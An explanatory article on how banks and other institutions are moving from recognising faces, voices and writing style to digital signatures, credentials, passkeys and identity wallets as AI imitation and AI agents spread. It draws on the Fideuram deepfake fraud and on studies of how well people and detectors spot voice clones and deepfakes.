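# The shift from recognition to cryptographic trust in institutions as AI agents multiply

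## What recognition and cryptographic proof each establish

Banks, employers, shops and public offices have to decide whether a request is genuine before acting on it. They have mostly relied on recognition. A teller knows a customer's face, a clerk knows the manager's voice, and colleagues know how each other write. Recognition-based trust means accepting a person or message as genuine because the face, voice, manner or writing style is familiar. The term also covers matching done by machines, such as the voice-biometric systems that many call centres use.

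In cryptographic trust, the relying party (the bank, shop, employer or service that has to decide) accepts a claim because it carries a digital signature that only the holder of a particular secret key could have made. The technique is decades old, and web browsers use it whenever they open a secure page. Interest in using it for ordinary dealings between people and institutions has grown because AI can now imitate faces, voices and prose, and because a growing share of legitimate requests comes from software, which has no face or voice to recognize.

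### Three questions in one phone call

A manager calls the accounts department and asks a clerk to pay a supplier $4,700 before the end of the day, and the clerk pays. Her decision involves three separate questions: who is asking, whether that person approved paying this exact amount to this payee, and whether they were entitled to approve it.

The call establishes identity, approval and entitlement together, but none of them strictly. The clerk identifies the manager by his voice. He approves the amount by saying it, but she may mishear him, and there is no record unless someone taped the call. She judges his entitlement by remembering that he runs purchasing, but she may have forgotten that his limit is 4,000 dollars. Because all three depend on his voice, a good imitation of it is enough to establish them all. Recognition does have one merit that cryptography cannot replace, which is that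 a clerk who knows the manager can hear that he sounds frightened or is asking for something out of character, and can call him back.

American payment law has long treated these matters separately. Under New York's rule, set out in *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (New York State Senate), a payment order is authorised if the person named as sender authorised it, or if the law of agency (the rules on when one person's act commits another) binds that person to it. But if the bank and customer have agreed on a security procedure for verifying orders, an order that passes it can bind the customer to pay "whether or not authorized", provided, among other conditions, that the procedure was commercially reasonable.

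Recognition alone does not qualify as a security procedure. The older New York definition, in the New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* (2014), ruled out relying only on comparing the signature on an order with a specimen on file. Minnesota's current text, in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Security Procedure* (2025), also rules out relying only on the fact that an order came from a known email address, internet address or telephone number. Recognition can still be part of a procedure, since the devices Minnesota allows include sounds and biometrics as well as codes, encryption and callbacks.

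### How a digital signature works

Digital signatures use a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner signs with the private key and keeps it secret. Anyone can have the public key, which lets them check signatures but not make them. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, approves three techniques for federal use: RSA, which dates from the 1970s, and ECDSA and EdDSA, which are newer and use elliptic curves.

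*Updated Digital Signature Standard Approved as Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 186-3* (Radack, 2009) describes the steps for creating and checking a digital signature, which apply to both RSA and ECDSA. The signer's software runs the message through a hash function, which reduces text of any length to a short, fixed-length number called the digest. It combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature, then sends the signature with the message. The relying party's software computes the digest again from the received message and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches it.

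Toy numbers make this concrete. Take RSA with a public key consisting of the modulus 33 and the exponent 3, and with 7 as the private exponent. As a stand-in for a real hash function, let the digest be the remainder after dividing the amount by 33. For the manager's order:

- Digest: 4,700 = 142 × 33 + 14, so the digest is 14.
- Signing: 14⁷ = 105,413,504, which leaves a remainder of 20 on division by 33. The signature is 20.
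- Checking: the bank calculates 20³ = 8,000 = 242 × 33 + 14. The result, 14, matches the digest that the bank worked out from the order, and the order passes.

Now someone between the firm and the bank changes the 4 to a 9. The bank computes the digest of 9,700, which is 31, but the old signature still yields 14, so the check fails. To make the altered order pass, the intruder would need a signature that yields 31, which can't be made without the private key.

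A modulus of 33 offers little protection, because anyone can see that 33 is 3 × 11 and work back from there to 7. A real RSA modulus of 2,048 bits has about 617 decimal digits, and no published method can factor a well-chosen one in practical time. The toy digest is weak too. The amount 9,716 also leaves a remainder of 14, so an intruder could reuse the manager's signature unchanged on an order for that amount. NIST therefore requires hash functions for which finding any two inputs with the same output is computationally infeasible. Real systems also compute the digest from the whole order, including the payee and date, and format it in ways that this example leaves out.

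### What a valid signature shows

According to Radack, after a successful signature check the bank knows that nobody has altered the information since the signer's software computed the digest, and that the signer controlled the private key matching the public key.

The key's holder may not be the manager. Anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message with it and, in NIST's own example, claim that the signatory was the President of the United States. The signature would still verify. If the relying party has no assurance about who owns a key, forging a signature is no harder than lying about one's name. NIST also warns that if the body that registers keys does not make applicants prove they hold the private key, a dishonest applicant may register someone else's public key under his own name and then claim that person's messages as his.

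A valid signature also does not rule out deception. If a forged invoice fools a manager into signing a payment to a thief, the signature will still pass the bank's check. In other cases, no person may have looked at the text at all. Radack lists uses that range from a substitute for a handwritten signature on a binding contract to a mark that a machine inserts automatically, only to indicate that a message passed through it. The mathematics is the same in both cases. A valid signature also does not show that the signer had authority, since a manager with a limit of 4,000 dollars can produce one on an order for 4,700.

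NIST's *Glossary* for its digital identity guidelines adds that signatures do not keep a message confidential or protect against replay. A thief who copies the signed order can send it again, and it will pass again unless the signed text contains something unique, such as a serial number, and the bank rejects any order whose number it has already processed.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, says that many identity systems predict whether someone is who they claim to be, whereas public-key cryptography supplies a "deterministic factor". It argues that AI may be able to fake a voice, a photo or a video, but cannot fake possession of a private key. This is right about the key. A voice match measures resemblance, which a better imitation increases, while a signature check either passes or fails, and imitating someone does not help to pass it. But a valid signature establishes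 only that the key signed the data. The link between the key and a person is only as good as the check that somebody once made of that person, so the group's article goes too far when it claims that signed credentials such as mobile driving licences let people prove definitively who they are.

### Certificates and credentials

A trusted third party usually links a key to a name. This party, a certification authority, checks who someone is and then signs what NIST calls a certificate, a short document containing the person's name and public key. When the manager's signed order arrives with his certificate, the bank checks the authority's signature on the certificate, takes the manager's public key from it, and uses that key to check the signature on the order.

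To check the certificate, the bank needs the authority's public key and a reason to trust that key. Another certificate can provide that reason, but the chain has to end at what the NIST glossary calls a trust anchor, which is a key that the relying party trusts because it came built into hardware or software, or arrived by a separate secure route. Every system of cryptographic trust depends on at least one such key, which is accepted for reasons that are not cryptographic.

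A certificate is one kind of credential, which is a signed statement by an issuer about a person, an organisation or an agent. (NIST uses "credential" more narrowly, for a record that ties an identity to a means of logging in.) Credentials can state much more than who owns a key. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the credential formats of the web standards body W3C, uses a university degree as its example. The university is the issuer. The graduate is the holder, who keeps the credential, perhaps in a digital wallet, and presents it when applying for a job. The employer, whose system checks the credential before deciding, is the relying party, or "verifier" in W3C's vocabulary. The credential contains claims (Pat is an alumnus of Example University), data about the credential, such as the issuer and the date from which it is valid,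 and a proof, typically a digital signature. An employer with the university's public key can check the signature without ringing the registrar.

W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) states that the verifiability of a credential does not imply that its claims are true. A diploma mill, for example, can sign its diplomas with sound cryptography. An employer who checks the signature learns that the institution issued the diploma and that nobody has changed it since, but still has to judge whether the institution is credible.

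### Authentication and authorisation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) defines authentication as confirming an entity's identity, and authorisation as determining which actions that identity may perform. With a key pair, a service can authenticate a user by sending a number it has never sent before, having the user's device sign it, and checking the signature. A thief can't reuse a recorded exchange because the service sends a different number each time. The service then applies its own rules to decide what the user is authorised to do, for example that purchasing managers may spend up to 4,000 dollars.

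A bank can verify a customer's identity and her right to make a payment without verifying that she approved it. The NIST glossary illustrates this with cross-site request forgery, in which a customer has her bank open in one browser window and clicks a malicious link in an email in another. If the bank's site is vulnerable, the click can trigger a large transfer. The bank has authenticated the right customer, and she is entitled to move her own money, but she never approved this payment. Her signature over the text of the order would be stronger evidence of approval, provided that her device showed her the text before signing.

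Much authorisation on the web runs on OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without giving it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server the site trusts, which issues the printing service an access token, a string of characters that stands for a specific scope (what it permits) and lifetime. Under the older practice of sharing the password, the printing service could have done anything she could, and she could have revoked its access only by changing the password, which would also have locked out every other app that used it.

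### Requests from AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending messages or buying goods, with little step-by-step supervision. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. South and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a holiday. It may not need permission to search the web for ideas, but it does need permission to read the user's calendar or pay for the flight.

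The airline has no voice to recognise when an agent sends it a request. If the agent signs the request, the airline can confirm that it came from a particular piece of software, such as a well-known travel assistant. But that software may be working for a hundred thousand customers at the same time, and the airline cannot tell from the signature alone which of them wants the seat and will pay for it. An agent's request therefore raises a fourth question, which is whom the agent is acting for. The same question arises when a human assistant rings on the manager's behalf, but the clerk usually knows whose assistant she is.

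*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, combines the questions into one that a service has to answer each time: may this agent perform this action, on behalf of this entity, at this time? To answer it, the service must authenticate the agent software and the user separately and have a record of the permissions the user meant to grant. At present, services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from the user's own, so if something goes wrong, their records do not show which of the two acted.

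Approval also becomes harder to establish. When someone presses a payment button in an ordinary app, the service can log a clear signal of approval. An agent, as South points out, may have to infer what its principal wanted and how far its authority goes from a forwarded email thread, or from a scanned invoice with a spoken command. If it then signs an order with its own key, the signature is good evidence of what the agent sent. Evidence of what the principal allowed has to come from the principal. Its cryptographic form is a delegation credential, a signed statement that a named agent may do specified things for a named principal, within stated limits.

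## Why recognition fails as imitation improves and agents multiply

An institution that relies on recognition accepts a forger whose imitation is good enough, and turns away an AI agent that has real authority but does not look or sound like its principal. Imitation has already cost banks large sums. The deception in a 2026 fraud in Italy can be followed message by message.

### The Fideuram fraud

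In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of Intesa Sanpaolo's private banking arm, Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, the parent bank's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed sources for what happened next. A caller who appeared to be a senior partner at a prominent law firm confirmed the instruction, but the lawyer's voice had been replicated with AI. Molesini told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers, mainly to China and Hong Kong, and €95 million left the bank.

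Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities abroad. It got back roughly €53 million with help from authorities in China, Portugal and Italy. Some €36 million is still missing, having passed through a network of accounts into cryptocurrency. (The rounded figures leave about €6 million unexplained.)

Several details made the request plausible. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which follows the Corriere della Sera's reconstruction, the message said technical problems prevented Intesa from making the payments itself. The sum was normal for such an operation at a bank that manages €450 billion. Molesini knew the lawyer personally and thought he was hearing the lawyer's voice. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm then supplied the account details.

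If Fideuram had required a digital signature on every internal payment instruction, Molesini's order to his finance department would still have carried a valid one, because he really gave it, and so would the department's own transfer orders. The forgeries all came earlier, in the WhatsApp message, the call and the emails to Molesini, so only a signature on those could have helped. If he had been required to ignore any request from the parent bank without Messina's signature, the thieves would have needed Messina's private key. A signature from the law firm would have been weaker protection, because it would have shown who sent the account details but not whether Intesa wanted the money moved.

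The rule would also have worked only if the recipient refused to accept an excuse for a missing signature. The sender had blamed technical problems for one irregularity and could have blamed them for that too. Taking the decision away from the person under pressure would therefore be safer. For example, the payment system could refuse any transfer on the parent bank's behalf until it has the chief executive's signed request.

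Il Post recounts an earlier case, from 2024, in which an employee of a Hong Kong firm received a written message about a confidential transaction and was suspicious of it. The employee then joined a video conference where a familiar face, the head of finance, seemed to confirm the request. This removed the employee's doubt, and the firm lost 25 million dollars. The video was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person.

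### Voices

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested whether people mistake a voice clone for the person it copies and, separately, whether they can tell that it is a clone. The study used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to copy the voices of 220 US residents from two recorded responses each. In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some of the voices were synthetic. The median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time for a real voice and its clone, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices.

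In the other experiment, 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These listeners did not know the speakers, and the clips averaged about five seconds. A clerk who has worked with a manager for years has more to go on, and Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips more accurately. But unlike the listeners in the experiment, the clerk is not listening for clones, and knowing the lawyer did not protect Molesini.

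Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found listeners even less able to tell the difference. Fifty listeners in Britain heard 40 real voices and clones of those voices. They called 62% of the real voices human and 58% of the clones, a gap that was not statistically significant. When the team repeated the test with new listeners and a wider mix of voices, the figures were 72% and 70%. The researchers had cut breaths and other noises from all the recordings, which may have removed clues that a live call would contain. But they collected the answers in October 2024, and cloning has improved since.

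Training has not yet helped much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that a brief course changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make their answers more accurate.

Voice-biometric software typically converts a recording into a list of numbers, compares it with a list made from the customer's earlier recordings, and accepts the caller if the two are similar enough. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, set the threshold so strictly that only one impostor in 10,000 would pass with an ordinary human voice. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available tools, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. The clones passed 43%, 56% and 83% of the time, depending on the tool. Clones can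 pass a threshold that stops nearly all human impostors because they reproduce the features that the software compares.

The paper describes its targets as commercial systems, but the verifier in its methods section is a published design that the team trained itself, so the percentages do not measure any particular bank's product. A bank may also use a separate detector that looks for traces of synthesis. Hong and colleagues built one and reported its equal error rate, the rate at the setting where it misses fakes and rejects genuine speech equally often. This was 0.83% on speech from the cloning tools used in training, but 24.84% on 326 clips, about half of them from eight speech generators not used in training. Background noise also raised the error rate, to 16.24%, but training on noisy recordings brought it down to 2.55%. New generators are harder to prepare for because an attacker can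 use one released last week.

### Faces and video

People do about as badly with still pictures. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted real photographs from AI-made ones chosen to be difficult, and were right 54% of the time. But accuracy depends heavily on the generator. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators and found that the newer, more advanced ones did not always produce harder fakes. Training people to spot typical flaws, such as hair that merges into skin, improved accuracy in most conditions, and a follow-up test five months later showed no significant decline.

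This is more encouraging than the voice experiments, but it may not carry over to a live conversation. Some of the flaws that Guo and colleagues catalogued, such as small oval patterns in the skin, become clear only under magnification, and a clerk on a video call can't stop to magnify the manager's face. The faces in their study also didn't depict real people. Spotting such faces is useful against invented job applicants, but a clerk dealing with an impostor has to decide whether the caller is really the manager.

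*You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) used a task closer to the clerk's. Its 24 participants watched videos and judged whether the speaker was the person named. They were right 80.8% of the time overall and 73.3% of the time on fakes, so they accepted more than a quarter of them. The percentages are rough because there were so few participants.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether viewers could identify the output of seven recent video generators, using silent five-second clips of one person speaking to an audience, a camera or an interviewer. Viewers correctly identified 52.6% of the generated clips, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other recent collections. They still had some ability to tell real from fake, because they judged 76% of the real clips to be real but only 47% of the generated ones, and people with no such ability would have judged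 both kinds real equally often. The paper's subtitle, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, therefore slightly overstates the result.

The same team ran nine published deepfake detectors on the clips. They scored each with AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real video, so 50% is chance. The nine scored between 76% and 94% on an older type of deepfake, but only between 44% and 70% on the new clips. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, had similar results with face images. Fewer than half of the detectors they tried exceeded 60%, and ordinary JPEG compression made detection worse. The detectors in *DF26* had all been trained on an older collection of face manipulations. A company that retrains its detector every month might do better, but it would still be reacting to generators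 already in use.

### Writing style

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, warns that chat generators can quickly write official-sounding emails that mimic a company's chief executive. It does not measure how closely such emails match a particular executive's writing. A thief may not need a close match, because short, businesslike texts contain little personal style. For example, the WhatsApp message to Molesini had to convey a request and an excuse, and the emails had to supply account details. A long letter about shared work would give a colleague much more to compare.

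Genuine senders are also making writing style a weaker signal of identity. When a manager lets an AI tool draft his emails, a message that does not sound like him may still be his, so a clerk who treats odd phrasing as a warning will stop some genuine requests.

### What victims report losing

The FBI recorded 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It classed 22,364 of them as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. According to the FBI, criminals use AI in these scams to hold thousands of differently worded conversations at once and to fake endorsements by celebrities and executives.

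Frauds like the one at Fideuram fall mainly under business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or a supplier to obtain a payment. The FBI put losses from these frauds at $3.05 billion, of which $30.3 million came from the 135 complaints that mentioned AI. On the recorded figures, AI imitation of colleagues therefore accounts for about 1% of the losses, and most of these frauds succeed without it.

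The true share is probably higher, because the FBI relies on what victims report and notes that many do not realise AI played a part. Victims fooled by a good clone have no reason to mention one. The figures also do not show a trend, at least for people over 60, because the FBI did not record AI involvement in their complaints for 2023 or 2024. The €95 million (about $108 million) taken from Fideuram in a single case is more than three times the AI-linked total for business email compromise for all of 2025.

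### False alarms and missed fakes

When fakes are rare, most of the alarms raised by even an accurate detector can be false. For example, a call centre might receive 10,000 calls, 10 of them fake. Its detector flags 95% of fakes (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of genuine calls (its specificity).

- Fakes flagged: 95% of 10 = 9.5
- Genuine calls flagged: 1% of 9,990 = 99.9
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 99.9) = 8.7%

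About 9 alarms in 100 are real. Staff will question about ten honest customers for every thief, and after a few weeks they may stop taking the alarms seriously.

If attacks become common, alarms become more reliable, but more fakes get through. With 1,000 fakes among the 10,000 calls, 91% of alarms are real and 50 fakes pass. The table also shows a detector that misses 24.84% of fakes and flags 24.84% of real calls, the error rate that Hong and colleagues' detector had on unfamiliar generators.

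| Detector | Fakes in 10,000 calls | Fakes flagged | Fakes missed | Genuine calls flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 95% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 90 | 91% |
| 24.84% error both ways | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2,482 | 0.3% |
| 24.84% error both ways | 1,000 | 752 | 248 | 2,236 | 25% |

The call centre can set a higher threshold to reduce false alarms, but then it misses more fakes. Thieves can also call again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of slipping past and the attempts are independent, a thief who makes 14 has a 51% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Real attempts are not fully independent, since a clone that failed once may fail again for the same reason, and a bank can block a caller after several failures. But software can make the calls, so trying again takes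 the thief very little effort.

### When the authorised caller is a machine

Suppose the manager now has an AI agent place the firm's orders, and the agent calls a supplier in a stock synthetic voice. A supplier who checks the voice against the manager's will reject the agent, even though it has authority to order, but will accept a thief using a clone of the manager's voice.

The experiment by Lavan and colleagues suggests that an honest agent, which impersonates nobody, is more likely to sound artificial than a clone made for fraud. Besides the clones, they tested generic AI voices that copied no one in particular. When listeners heard both kinds mixed with real voices, they called 70% of the clones human but only 39% of the generic voices.

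Better detection of synthetic speech would not solve this, because a detector is useful against fraud only while honest callers have human voices. If 1,000 of the call centre's 10,000 calls came from legitimate agents with synthetic voices and 10 came from thieves with cloned voices, a perfect detector would flag 1,010 calls, but only 10 of them, about 1 in 100, would be fraudulent. Blocking every synthetic voice would stop the 10 thieves but also 1,000 authorised callers.

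The manager could give his agent a clone of his own voice. The agent would then pass the supplier's check, but so would a thief with a clone of the manager's voice, and the supplier could not tell them apart by ear. If many customers did the same, suppliers would get used to accepting clones.

A supplier that learns to recognise a customer's agent may still be unable to tell it from others. After a few months, the supplier's staff might know the agent's phrasing as well as they once knew the manager's, but other customers' agents may run on the same product and sound just like it. A thief could also subscribe to that product.

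### Checks that are still worth making

Institutions still have reason to pay attention to faces and voices, because a thief who has stolen a private key passes every signature check but may sound nothing like the key's owner. Some other checks that are often called recognition actually depend on a trusted channel or a shared secret, and those hold up much better against imitation.

Liveness checks are a form of machine recognition that aims to confirm that a camera is filming a real person at that moment, often by asking for a gesture such as a turn of the head. Identity services use them when enrolling new customers. An attacker can run a face-swap program on his own video and feed the result to the service through a virtual camera, which is software that imitates a webcam. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) staged 72 such attacks and 36 genuine sessions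 with six volunteers. Their system, which combined randomly chosen gestures with a deepfake detector, let through 2.8% of the attacks and rejected 11.1% of the genuine sessions.

The gestures raised the detector's AUROC from 88% when the subject held still to an average of 99%, because a moving face gives the swapping program more chances to make visible errors. But covering part of the face made one program harder to detect than when the subject sat still. This may be because the team ran that program with a feature that keeps hands in front of the swapped face, but they did not test it with the feature off. Timing was another clue, since genuine users typically satisfied a challenge in 3.1 seconds and attackers in 3.6 or 4.0, depending on the program.

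Asking for a random gesture defeats replayed recordings, as does sending a fresh number for the user's device to sign. But turning one's head requires no secret key, and a face-swap program will turn the false face to match. The protection therefore depends on how well current programs render the movement. Firc and colleagues advise services to retest their gestures as attack tools change. Their percentages come from two programs and six people of one broad ethnic group, so they don't show how a commercial service would perform.

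Behavioural signals are also a form of recognition, based on how someone acts instead of how they look. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) examines how a phone moves while its owner takes a selfie. With 30 participants, the best method reached an equal error rate of 1.07% when people used the same phone in the same session, but the research leaves other phones, later sessions and real injection attacks for future work. An agent doesn't hold a phone, so this signal would be no use for checking its requests. A bank can still compare payments with the customer's past ones, whether a person or an agent sends them. Fideuram spotted irregularities in the transfers soon after they began and recovered more than half of the money.

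A call-back depends on a trusted channel. The clerk hangs up and rings the manager on a number the firm already has on file. She may recognise his voice, but the protection comes from the number, because a thief with a perfect clone of his voice would not be the one who answers. Molesini could have rung Messina this way. If he had rung a number given in the message or the emails, he might have reached the thieves again.

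Calling back to confirm a request fails if a thief controls the phone number. In a SIM swap, a criminal gets the phone company to move the victim's number to his own phone. The FBI recorded 971 SIM-swap complaints in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million. A clerk can also confirm an agent's request by calling its principal, but this becomes impractical when there are many requests. At three minutes a call, confirming 1,000 orders a day would take 50 hours of staff time, and principals would have to answer calls about purchases they had delegated to avoid the trouble.

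A code word is a shared secret. If the manager and the clerk agree on one in person, a clone that does not know it fails however good it sounds. Asking the caller about something only the two of them should know works the same way, except that old emails or social media may contain the answer. A code word is close to cryptographic trust because it depends on what the caller knows, not whom he resembles. But the manager reveals it whenever he uses it, so anyone who overhears the call can use it next time unless they change it after each call. The clerk also knows it, so she could not prove to a court that the manager said it. Unlike a signature, it is also not tied to the amount, so a caller with the right word can ask for $4,700 or $47,000.

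## Tying a key to a person or an organisation

A signature avoids a code word's weaknesses, but before anyone can rely on the manager's signature, somebody has to establish that the key is his. Each time he loses his key, somebody has to do the same for the replacement.

### The life of a person's key

Before a key is used, an issuer checks who someone is and ties the key to them, a step called enrolment. On the manager's first day, the firm's IT staff might look at his passport and ask him to register his phone. The phone generates a key pair, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the staff, who record it against his name. From then on, the firm treats any signature that verifies with that public key as his.

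Many phones can hold a private key in a protected chip that signs on request but never releases the key. A security key, a small device that the owner plugs into a computer or taps on a phone, works the same way. Copying the phone's files doesn't give a thief the private key, and someone who steals the phone still has to unlock it with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. The phone checks these itself and sends no picture to the bank, so a thief elsewhere can't pass the check by sending the bank a deepfake.

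The alternative is to let Apple, Google or a password manager put encrypted copies of the keys on the owner's other devices. Losing a phone then matters much less. But a thief who takes over the account used to sync them, and gets past the protections on the stored keys, has every key.

If the manager loses his phone but has registered a second key, he can sign in with that and delete the lost one. If he has no second key, he must persuade the firm to accept a new key without any signature from the old one. Recovery is then a second enrolment, often a hurried one because he can't work until it is finished. If an emailed link is enough to reset the account, anyone who gets into his mailbox can take it over, however strong his key is.

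### How a passkey works

A passkey is a key pair for signing in to one website or app, usually in place of a password.

1. When the manager creates a passkey at his bank, his phone makes a new key pair for the bank's web address and sends the bank the public key. It makes a different pair for every other site. A thief who breaks into the bank's database finds only public keys.
2. When he returns, the bank sends a challenge, the fresh number that the phone is to sign.
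3. His browser adds the address of the page he is actually visiting. The phone looks for a key belonging to that address, asks him to unlock it, and signs data that include the number and the address.
4. The bank checks the signature, the number and the address.

Suppose a thief copies the bank's site at an address with one letter changed, and forwards the real bank's challenge to the copy. The manager may overlook the changed letter, but his phone has no key for that address, and the browser will not let the page ask for the real bank's key. If the bank texted him a code instead, he would type it into the false page and the thief would pass it to the bank within seconds.

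This protection covers only signing in. Afterwards, the bank usually gives the browser a session cookie, a bearer token that works for whoever holds it. Malicious software that steals the cookie can use the account without the passkey.

### Signing in and signing a payment

An ordinary passkey signature is good evidence that the manager's phone was present and unlocked, but the signed data does not include the $4,700 amount. Malicious software in his browser could send a different order after he signs in.

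The bank can close this gap by including the payment's details in what the phone signs. The phone displays the payee and the amount, the manager approves them, and the signature covers both, so the bank can detect any later change. European payment rules already require something similar for most online payments, where the authentication code must be specific to the amount and the payee.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a stricter version that their company, ChainIT, sells. Being signed in never counts as authority to pay, and each approval covers a digest of the payer, payee, destination account, amount, currency, fees and period of validity, among other fields. The paper lists ordinary failures that this would catch, such as when two people approve a batch of payments on a screen that doesn't match the file the firm later sends, or when a supplier's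 account number changes after someone has approved the invoice. The digest catches neither if the approver's device displays false details.

### The EU Digital Identity Wallet

A passkey shows a bank that the same customer has returned, but not her legal name, which government digital wallets are meant to supply. EU law requires every member state to offer at least one wallet, an app that holds credentials such as an identity card, a driving licence and education records. Use is voluntary and generally free, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA).

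The central credential, person identification data, contains facts such as the holder's name and date of birth. In the German design, the user first authenticates with the chip in her national identity card. The issuer then signs her data together with a public key, and the wallet controls the matching private key. *Ecosystem Architecture*, from Germany's interior ministry (BMI), specifies that the private key is kept in secure hardware on a server, because the designers judged the protection in ordinary phones too weak for the EU's highest level of assurance.

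When a bank asks for a user's details, the wallet first validates the bank's access certificate, which every relying party has. The EU Digital Identity Wallet's *Annex 2 High Level Requirements* require this check and forbid the wallet from sending anything until the user agrees. The bank then receives the attributes it requested, the issuer's signature, and a new signature made with the wallet's key. BMI's *PID Issuance and Presentation* explains that the new signature protects against cloning and ties the presentation to one transaction. A thief who copies the data therefore cannot present it elsewhere.

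The wallet must also support selective disclosure, which lets the holder reveal some attributes and withhold others. The issuer signs a list of digests instead of the attributes themselves, with each digest computed from one attribute and a random number. To buy wine, the holder reveals only the entry "over 18" and its random number, and the shop recomputes that digest and looks for it in the signed list. The random numbers stop the shop from working out the other attributes. Without them, it could compute the digests of all 36,500 or so birth dates in the past century and see which one was on the list.

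Few Europeans can use any of this yet. The deadline is 24 December 2026, but on 26 October *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker from the wallet company iGrant.io, counted only three wallets in production: Denmark's AltID, France's France Identité and Italy's IT-Wallet. All three were still waiting for formal notification to the EU, and AltID could prove age and identity but lacked the wallet's full functions. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) had also counted three in September. Romania's ROWallet may be a fourth. *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026) reported its launch, although the tracker's entry for Romania, dated a few weeks earlier, shows a closed pilot. Poland's mObywatel app has nearly 10 million users, but in September the government was still adding the EU wallet's functions.

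On 2 December a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline for the EU digital identity wallet, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The Commission was still developing the certification requirements. Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on 2 January 2027. In September the ministry still had security problems to solve, and Leisegang (2026), in *Das sind die Hürden zum Start der digitalen Brieftasche „d‑you“*, reported that the government might postpone the launch if risks remained. IT Finanzmagazin's *D-You* (2026) still gave the January date in late November. Hesse (2026), in *EUDI-Wallet wird d-you*, expects about 40 partners at the start, with proof of age, contracts and opening bank accounts among the first uses.

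The wallets also have to work with each other's software. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* reports that at a testing event in late 2025, 74% of the tests between participants' systems succeeded, but only 44% of those against the EU's reference software did. Only 11 member states brought a wallet to test.

### How an officer proves a role

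A supplier who receives a contract digitally signed by a firm's finance director needs to know that the firm exists, that the signer holds that post and that the signing key is hers. A national identity wallet establishes only her name. The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier, or vLEI, is a set of credentials designed to establish all three.

It builds on the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that banks and regulators use to tell companies apart. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss non-profit body, oversees the codes. They are public, so quoting one proves nothing about who is quoting it. The vLEI adds signatures, in a chain with four links:

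1. GLEIF holds the root key and signs a credential for each organisation that it has qualified as a vLEI issuer.
2. The issuer checks that a company has a valid identifier and that the people applying may represent it, then signs a credential for the company.
3. The company's representatives authorise a credential for a named officer, such as the finance director.
4. The issuer checks the officer's identity and her post, and signs a credential that ties her name, her role and the company's identifier to her key.

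For roles that appear in no official register, such as purchasing manager, the company can sign the credential itself.

The supplier's software works backwards from the contract, checking it against the officer's key, her role credential against the issuer's key, and the issuer's credential against GLEIF's. It also checks that the company authorised the role and that nobody has withdrawn any of the credentials. The supplier needs to trust only GLEIF's key in advance, so it can check a company it has never dealt with.

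The role credential does not necessarily state how much the officer may spend, so an order above the purchasing manager's limit could still verify up to GLEIF. A supplier can infer much more about an officer's authority from the title "chief executive" than from "purchasing manager". Several representatives can share control of the company's key, so that no one of them can appoint a false finance director alone. This makes the company's credential harder to misuse than an ordinary employee's key, though the whole arrangement still depends on the issuer having identified the right representatives at the start.

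### Recognition at enrolment and recovery

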